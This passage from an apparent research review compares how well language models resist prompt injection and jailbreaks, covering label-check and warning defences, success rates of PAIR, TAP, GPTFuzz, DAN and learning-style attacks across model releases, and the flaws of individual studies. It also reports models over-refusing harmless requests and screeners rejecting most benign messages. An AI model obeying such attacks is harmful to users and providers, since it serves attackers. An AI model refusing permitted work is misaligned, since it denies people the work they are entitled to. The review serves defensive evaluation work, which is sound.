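Another model can screen the text for attacks before the classifier sees it, but that model then has to make the difficult judgement. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each text was safe to pass on, it stopped practically all the attacks. It also rejected 83% of the ordinary messages intended for the spam filter and 93% of those intended for the hate detector. A hate detector has to read hateful messages, so a screening model that rejects them makes it useless.

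### What a list of permitted labels can prevent

A common defense against these attacks is to reject any answer that isn't a valid label. This is easy to do for a classifier, and it keeps hidden prompts, insults and malware out of any single answer. A summarizer has no equivalent protection because almost any text could be a summary. In tests on GPT-4, the check failed to detect any of the attacks on summarization and grammar correction.

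For classifiers, average results understate the risk. The check missed 17% of attacks on the spam filter, averaged over the seven injected tasks, but it missed 95% of the label flips, which account for about four fifths of that average. The 95% is the figure that matters to the provider, because a spammer has little reason to make the filter correct someone's grammar.

Developers can also add a warning to the prompt that malicious users may try to change the instructions. The table compares both defences on GPT-4. The columns for other injected tasks show the average published success value across the six tasks that differ from the target.

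| Target task | Flips, no defence | Flips, with warning | Other tasks, no defence | Other tasks, with warning | Flips missed by label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 77% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Hate detection | 72% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Inference | 90% | 74% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 97% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.41 | 100% |
| Spam detection | 95% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.23 | 95% |

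The warning worked much better against a change of task than against a label flip. On hate detection, it almost eliminated other injected tasks but still let through 60% of flips, possibly because an instruction to classify a message closely resembles the developer's own, so the model can obey both the warning and the attacker. Both defences therefore protect least against label flips, the attack that someone targeting a classifier is most likely to want.

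How the developer enforces the list of permitted labels affects how easy attacks are to detect. If the software rejects invalid answers, someone can investigate a failed attack because it leaves an invalid answer, such as a poem in place of a label. If the software instead prevents the model from generating anything except a permitted label, the same attack produces a label, which may be wrong, and there is no invalid answer to investigate.

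Rejecting invalid answers also causes problems. GPT-4 gave invalid answers to 13% of ordinary messages in the hate-detection task, and the software needs a rule for any message without a valid answer. Publishing these messages would help people who post abuse, but blocking them would let an attacker silence someone by adding text to their message. Liu and colleagues point out that detecting an attack isn't enough, because the application still can't do its task until the original text is recovered.

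More elaborate detectors can do better against some attacks. The best one in the same study asks the model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the key doesn't appear, the text probably contains an instruction that the model followed. The detector missed at most 12% of the strongest attacks on any target task and raised few false alarms. But it missed 77% of sentiment flips when the attacker used a simpler method, which changed most of the labels without stopping the model from repeating the key.

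Later work suggests that results from a few fixed attacks are unreliable. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested existing defences against varied attacks, including some adapted to the defence, and found the defences less successful than earlier studies had reported. They also argue that researchers should check whether a defence damages a model's general abilities. *PIArena* (2026) finds that most injection benchmarks still lack the framework needed to evaluate defences comprehensively.

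A developer who needs only one classifier could avoid a general chatbot. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Piet and colleagues that trains a model for a single task, starting from one that never learned to follow instructions, so the resulting model should ignore planted instructions. It could still misread altered words, as the BERT models did under AdvGLUE's attacks. The best earlier model on that benchmark's leaderboard scored 65.77% on the altered texts, below both GPT models, although the attacks had been designed for an older kind of model.

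The safest way to use a valid label therefore depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. An email provider can tolerate some spam in the inbox if recipients can report it. An employer whose software rejects applicants automatically may never learn which labels were wrong, so someone should read at least a sample of the rejected CVs as well as the accepted ones.

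## Do newer model versions resist better?

Newer model versions usually resist well-known jailbreaks better than older ones, but they have improved less steadily against attacks that software writes or adapts. Some have also become worse at labelling altered text.

### Size and obedience

Rao and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded less often as models got larger, up to OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The success rate then rose for code-davinci-002, a related model for writing code, and for gpt-3.5-turbo. They link this rise to extra training in following instructions or doing particular tasks. Training that makes a model better at following its developer's instructions might also make it more likely to follow an attacker's.

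This trend is based on GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 seems to have labeled too many attempts as successful. The human labels are more reliable, but they cover only four models and leave out text-davinci-002, where the trend changes direction.

| Model | Left its task | Attacker achieved purpose | Second figure as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 58% | 11% | 19% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 34% | 20% | 59% |
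| gpt-3.5-turbo | 34% | 18% | 53% |
| code-davinci-002 | 27% | 13% | 48% |

The last column roughly shows how often a model that left its task did what the attacker wanted. Training in following instructions may explain the pattern, since FLAN-T5-XXL and gpt-3.5-turbo had it and OPT didn't. Size doesn't explain it, because OPT has 175 billion parameters and FLAN-T5-XXL only 11 billion. The evidence is thin, though, because the counts are small. If each model supplied 200 of the 800 labelled outputs, attackers achieved their purpose about 36 times on gpt-3.5-turbo and 22 times on OPT.

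In work on classifiers, larger models also tended to be easier to divert with planted instructions, and GPT-4 followed *DECODINGTRUST*'s altered moral standards far more often than GPT-3.5 did. But developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority and to refuse harmful ones, so better instruction-following doesn't have to make a model easier to attack.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 Turbo

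Liu and colleagues collected 78 jailbreaks from a ChatGPT website in early 2023 and tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They wrote five questions on each of eight subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They sent every combination of jailbreak and question to each model five times, which took 31,200 queries and cost about $402. People judged whether each answer broke the policy.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
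|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | 100% | 100% |
| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% |
| Fraud and deception | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Violating privacy | 86.4% | 70.1% |
| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 79.3% | 65.9% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 73.4% | 45.2% |

These counts give an overall success rate of 87.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.6% for GPT-4. The paper's text gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, apparently by mistake. Both success rates overstate jailbreaking success, because neither model restricted the first two subjects in practice. GPT-4 answered all 50 plain questions about them. Without those subjects, the rates are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.1% for GPT-4.

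GPT-4 was clearly more resistant, but about two thirds of the attacks still worked. The jailbreaks made a difference, since GPT-4 answered none of the 25 questions about illegal activities that were asked without one. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resisted better because it better understood the meaning of its output. They didn't test this, and the reason may instead be that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more refusals.

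The attacks were changing too. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Fifty of each version's attempts were on the two unrestricted subjects, and on the other 150 DAN 5.0 succeeded 43 times. Liu and colleagues say the versions differed because OpenAI had begun to block the older patterns and people had rewritten the prompt in response. Someone who tested only DAN 5.0 would have concluded that the model resisted DAN fairly well.

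### Ten dated releases

OpenAI also releases new versions of a model under the same general name, distinguished by date. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) compared ten such releases in *Robustness Over Time* and later extended the study to newer models. They are a different team from the one that tested the 78 jailbreaks.

The researchers used three automated attacks. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising its prompt. TAP builds on PAIR by exploring several lines of revision and discarding the less promising ones. GPTFuzz makes random changes to jailbreak templates written by people. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the researchers reported the share it counted as refusals. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share not counted as refusals.

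| Release | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 28.7% | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 2.5% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46.3% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.8% | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 15.0% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
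| GPT-4, April 2024 | 30.6% | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 46.3% | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 31.9% | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 28.1% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

Nearly all the published rates match whole numbers out of 160, so a difference of two or three points is only a few questions.

Only GPT-4o improved on every measure with each release. GPT-3.5 became more resistant in November 2023 but lost most of that gain against the three attacks in January 2024. GPT-4 improved against all three attacks until January 2024, but in April GPTFuzz's success rate against it rose from 46% to 86%.

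Resistance fell most when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Every GPT-4o release was easier to attack with PAIR and TAP than every GPT-4 release, and a developer who switched in May 2024 would have seen PAIR's success rate rise from 37% to 89%. The researchers think OpenAI then worked on GPT-4o's resistance because jailbreaks had become a prominent topic, but the last GPT-4o release was still slightly less resistant to PAIR than any GPT-3.5 release.

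Some attacks worked less often than plain questions. TAP got harmful answers from GPT-4's June 2023 release 37.5% of the time, compared with 46.3% for plain questions. TAP's rewriting may have changed the question so that the model gave a harmless answer, which GPT-4 then graded as a refusal.

The researchers also calculated a performance drop rate. If a model refuses a share $c$ of plain questions and a share $a$ of disguised ones, then

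$$\text{drop} = \frac{c - a}{c}$$

For PAIR, GPT-4's June 2023 release has a drop rate of $(0.537 - 0.500)/0.537 = 0.07$, and its January 2024 release has one of $(0.850 - 0.681)/0.850 = 0.20$. The June release gave harmful answers to half the attacks and the January release to less than a third, yet the June release looks more robust by this measure. As with MLCommons's resilience gap, a model with a low score before the attack has less room to drop. The researchers acknowledge that the drop rate can't be the only measure.

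Open models don't improve steadily either. Among the smallest Llama models, Llama 2 resisted the attacks best, and Llama 3 did worst against GPTFuzz and TAP. The newest small Qwen model was more resistant than its predecessors, but the newest 32-billion-parameter version was less resistant under attack. The Llama results need some caution because even versions without chat training appeared to refuse almost every plain question. Such models are unlikely to refuse, so the judge may have counted rambling or irrelevant text as refusals.

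### The same releases as classifiers

*Robustness Over Time* also covers five classification tasks, using altered texts from AdvGLUE, a benchmark that *DECODINGTRUST* used too. In some tests, the researchers altered the developer's instruction, either alone or along with the text, sometimes just by adding a random string of characters.

The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 had resisted jailbreaks best in its family, but it was the worst classifier. Without worked examples in the prompt, it classified unaltered film-review sentences with 18.9% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the June release and 74.2% for the January one. Its accuracy fell to 3.8% when the instruction was altered. It also had the largest relative drop in 14 of 15 comparisons.

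The researchers found that this release often ignored the required answer format. Misjudged reviews alone can't explain its 18.9% accuracy, since guessing between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time. A program that checks for valid labels would catch formatting errors but not a flipped label. The release was plainly a bad replacement for an existing classifier, but the result is weaker evidence of whether an attacker could make it return the wrong valid label.

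The newest GPT-4 release in the study, from April 2024, was the worst of the four at classification on most tasks. On one inference task, given worked examples, it labelled 68.5% of unaltered items correctly, while the three earlier releases scored between 83.7% and 87.1%. With an altered instruction, it scored 65.2% and the others scored between 82.7% and 87.7%, so most of the gap existed before any attack. GPT-4o releases became steadily more resistant to jailbreaks, but the newer ones were not generally better classifiers.

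A developer may not choose when the model changes. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 every week from late January 2024, using the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo". On February 16, OpenAI switched that name from the June release to the January one. When prompts included no worked examples, accuracy fell on three of the five tasks and rose on the duplicate-question task. An application could therefore have started making different errors without a change to its code. GPT-4 changed little during the same weeks.

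### Did safety training damage the labels?

The researchers suspect that safety systems introduced with GPT-3.5's November release made it better at refusing but worse at other tasks. Their evidence about those systems is an OpenAI announcement of custom versions of ChatGPT, which is a weak basis for claims about how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

GPT-4's releases don't fit a simple trade-off between classification accuracy and resistance to attack, because the April 2024 release was both the worst classifier and the easiest to attack with GPTFuzz. Poor instruction-following might also explain the results for GPT-3.5's November release, since a model that follows instructions badly may fail both to give a label in the right format and to do what an attacker asks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the release refused every harmful question asked plainly.

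To test their idea, the researchers gave a small Qwen2 model extra safety training on about 20,000 examples. The table shows how the model performed before and after this training when the classification prompts included no worked examples.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses plain harmful questions | 31.2% | 81.2% |
| Refuses under GPTFuzz | 13.7% | 43.8% |
| Refuses under PAIR | 16.9% | 86.3% |
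| Refuses under TAP | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| Sentiment accuracy | 83.8% | 52.2% |
| Duplicate-question accuracy | 52.4% | 38.2% |
| Inference accuracy (MNLI) | 57.7% | 38.3% |
| Inference accuracy (QNLI) | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| Inference accuracy (RTE) | 1.9% | 17.2% |

The safety training worked, but three of the five classification scores fell sharply. (The paper's text lists QNLI among the tasks that got worse, but its figures show that QNLI improved and MNLI fell.) RTE and QNLI each have two possible answers, so the very low scores on them suggest format problems here too.

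The experiment doesn't show that learning to refuse caused the decline. The training examples came from a method that teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers. The classification test allowed only a very short answer, so a model trained this way might begin with an explanation and get no credit. The researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same number of harmless examples in the same style to see whether its labels also got worse.

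### Old tricks and automated attacks

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses HarmBench to compare four OpenAI releases from 2023 with five small DeepSeek models that were distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model. HarmBench's own classifier scored most of the results.

| Model | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | Transferred computer-generated strings | TAP variant |
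|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.8% | 3.1% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 22.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.7% | 2.6% | 22.3% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 34.4% | 30.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 40.0% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

Between the oldest GPT-3.5 release and GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell by about nine tenths. The TAP variant's success rate fell only from 63.0% to 57.7%. OpenAI seems to have learned to block the prompts people were sharing but to have gained little protection against software that writes new ones.

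GPT-3.5's November release complied with a third of plain harmful requests but only 3% of requests inside a human-written jailbreak. It had probably learned to recognize the style of popular jailbreaks more reliably than the harm in the request. In the study by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused harmless role-play, which suggests it had learned something similar.

Human-written jailbreaks worked about as often as plain requests on the DeepSeek models. Larger DeepSeek models were generally easier to attack. When Wu and colleagues used the models' own gradients to search for attack strings, the success rate was 33% on the smallest model and 55% on the largest, although it dropped to 36% on the second largest. They conclude that safety training has to keep pace with a model's size.

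The DeepSeek models did better than OpenAI's on copyright. GPT-4's June release reproduced copyrighted text in 11% of the copyright tests, while the DeepSeek models almost never did. But a small model may not have memorized the books, so the difference may not come from safety training. Wu and colleagues also report that every DeepSeek model prevented jailbreaks on chemical and biological subjects. That result is hard to rely on, because elsewhere they mention that the DeepSeek models' answers to transferred strings included detailed chemical synthesis plans.

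The published success rates for PAIR and for transferred strings are identical on GPT-4 (22.5%) and also on GPT-4 Turbo (22.3%). Two such matches suggest a copying error, so the PAIR figures for these models are best left aside.

### Which attack sets the ranking?

*A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models available by mid-2025 with 50 harmful requests and five attack methods. The results show how much a model's ranking can depend on the choice of attack. The paper's own method presents a request as a learner's question, which exploits the model's training to be helpful to curious people. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most resistant, with an attack success rate below 20%.

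For five popular models they also had GPT-5 judge the answers. The last two columns below come from the other five.

| Model | Learning-style | Persuasion | PAIR | DrAttack | MasterKey | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 96% | 54% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 32% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 90% | 22% | 22% | 0% | 46% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 82% | 38% | 20% | 10% | 49% | 96% |
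| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 86% | 38% | 54% | 0% | 53% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 82% | 40% | 72% | 2% | 55% | 82% |

DrAttack splits a request into fragments for the model to reassemble, and MasterKey adds a role-play command. Claude 4 is the safest of the five models by average attack success, and Qwen3-32B is the least safe. The order is almost reversed when the models are ranked by the most successful attack against each. This second ranking matters more to an attacker who can choose a method, because trying the four other methods that failed takes little effort. The average describes attackers who pick methods at random.

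The highest figures may overstate the danger. The judge counted any restricted or harmful content related to the original goal as a success, even if it gave no usable instructions. GPT-4 rated the successful learning-style answers from a group of vulnerable models at 1.38 out of 2 for practicality. The test also put PAIR at a disadvantage because Luo and colleagues sent its final prompts only once, whereas PAIR would normally adapt its prompt to each model's replies.

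The researchers then changed the harmful requests into harmless ones, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. Several models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, refused these around 20 percentage points more often than the learning-style attacks. The models seem to have reacted more to alarming words than to what the user wanted. A fair comparison of versions therefore needs harmless requests too, as in Scale AI's *Fortress*.

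### Results that can't be joined

Two of these studies tested the same four OpenAI releases. Comparing their results is one way to check whether the studies can be combined into a single trend from 2023 to the present.

| Release | Plain, *Robustness Over Time* | Plain, Wu and colleagues | TAP, *Robustness Over Time* | TAP variant, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 71.3% | 63.0% |
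| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% | 33.8% | 61.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46.3% | 20.9% | 37.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 8.8% | 9.7% | 30.6% | 57.7% |

The two studies disagree even on the direction of some changes. GPT-3.5's November release stopped answering plain harmful questions altogether in one study, but answered them more often than before in the other. Moving from GPT-3.5's June release to GPT-4's nearly halved TAP's success rate in one study and barely reduced it in the other. The studies used different questions and judges, and may also have used different versions of TAP.

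PAIR succeeded on GPT-4o at least 77.5% of the time in *Robustness Over Time* but only 22% of the time in the later comparison by Luo and colleagues. The reuse of old PAIR prompts could account for much of this gap, so the lower figure is not good evidence that OpenAI had solved most of the problem.

Two other comparisons would be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues tried human-written prompts on GPT-4 in spring 2023 and succeeded about 66% of the time on restricted subjects. Wu and colleagues tried different human-written prompts on the June release and succeeded 12% of the time. The drop doesn't measure two months' progress, because the prompts, questions and judges all changed. Rao and colleagues' trend doesn't belong in the same series, because they mostly measured whether a model left its task, not whether it produced forbidden output.

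Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. They support the claim that OpenAI's models became much better at resisting shared, human-written jailbreaks during 2023, and that GPT-4o became more resistant during 2024. They don't show that resistance improved steadily against all attacks or from each model to the next.

### The model, the filter and the cost of an attack

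A product may include a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers. If the company improves this filter, a new version can seem safer even if the model itself refuses no more often. Wu and colleagues say that the OpenAI service they used applied no extra moderation, so their results describe the models' own behaviour. Luo and colleagues also sent requests directly to the models. They caution that chat applications often retain earlier refusals and may then refuse more readily.

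If a model refuses a share $r$ of attacks and a filter stops a share $f$ of the rest, the overall success rate is

$$(1 - r)(1 - f)$$

Suppose a model refuses 40% of attacks and a filter stops 95% of the rest, so 3% succeed. If the next version refuses only 20%, the success rate rises to 4%, and users would hardly notice that the model had become much weaker. A developer who used the new version without the filter would face an 80% success rate instead of 60%. Published results for a whole product are therefore a poor guide to how well the model resists attacks when another company builds on it alone.

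A low success rate also doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs to do. In early 2023 anyone could copy DAN 9.0 from a website and expect it to work on almost any question, judging by those 200 attempts. FAR.AI's 2026 search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the best-protected systems have become much harder to attack with a single general-purpose prompt. The same search found a low-effort universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so newer models aren't always resistant.
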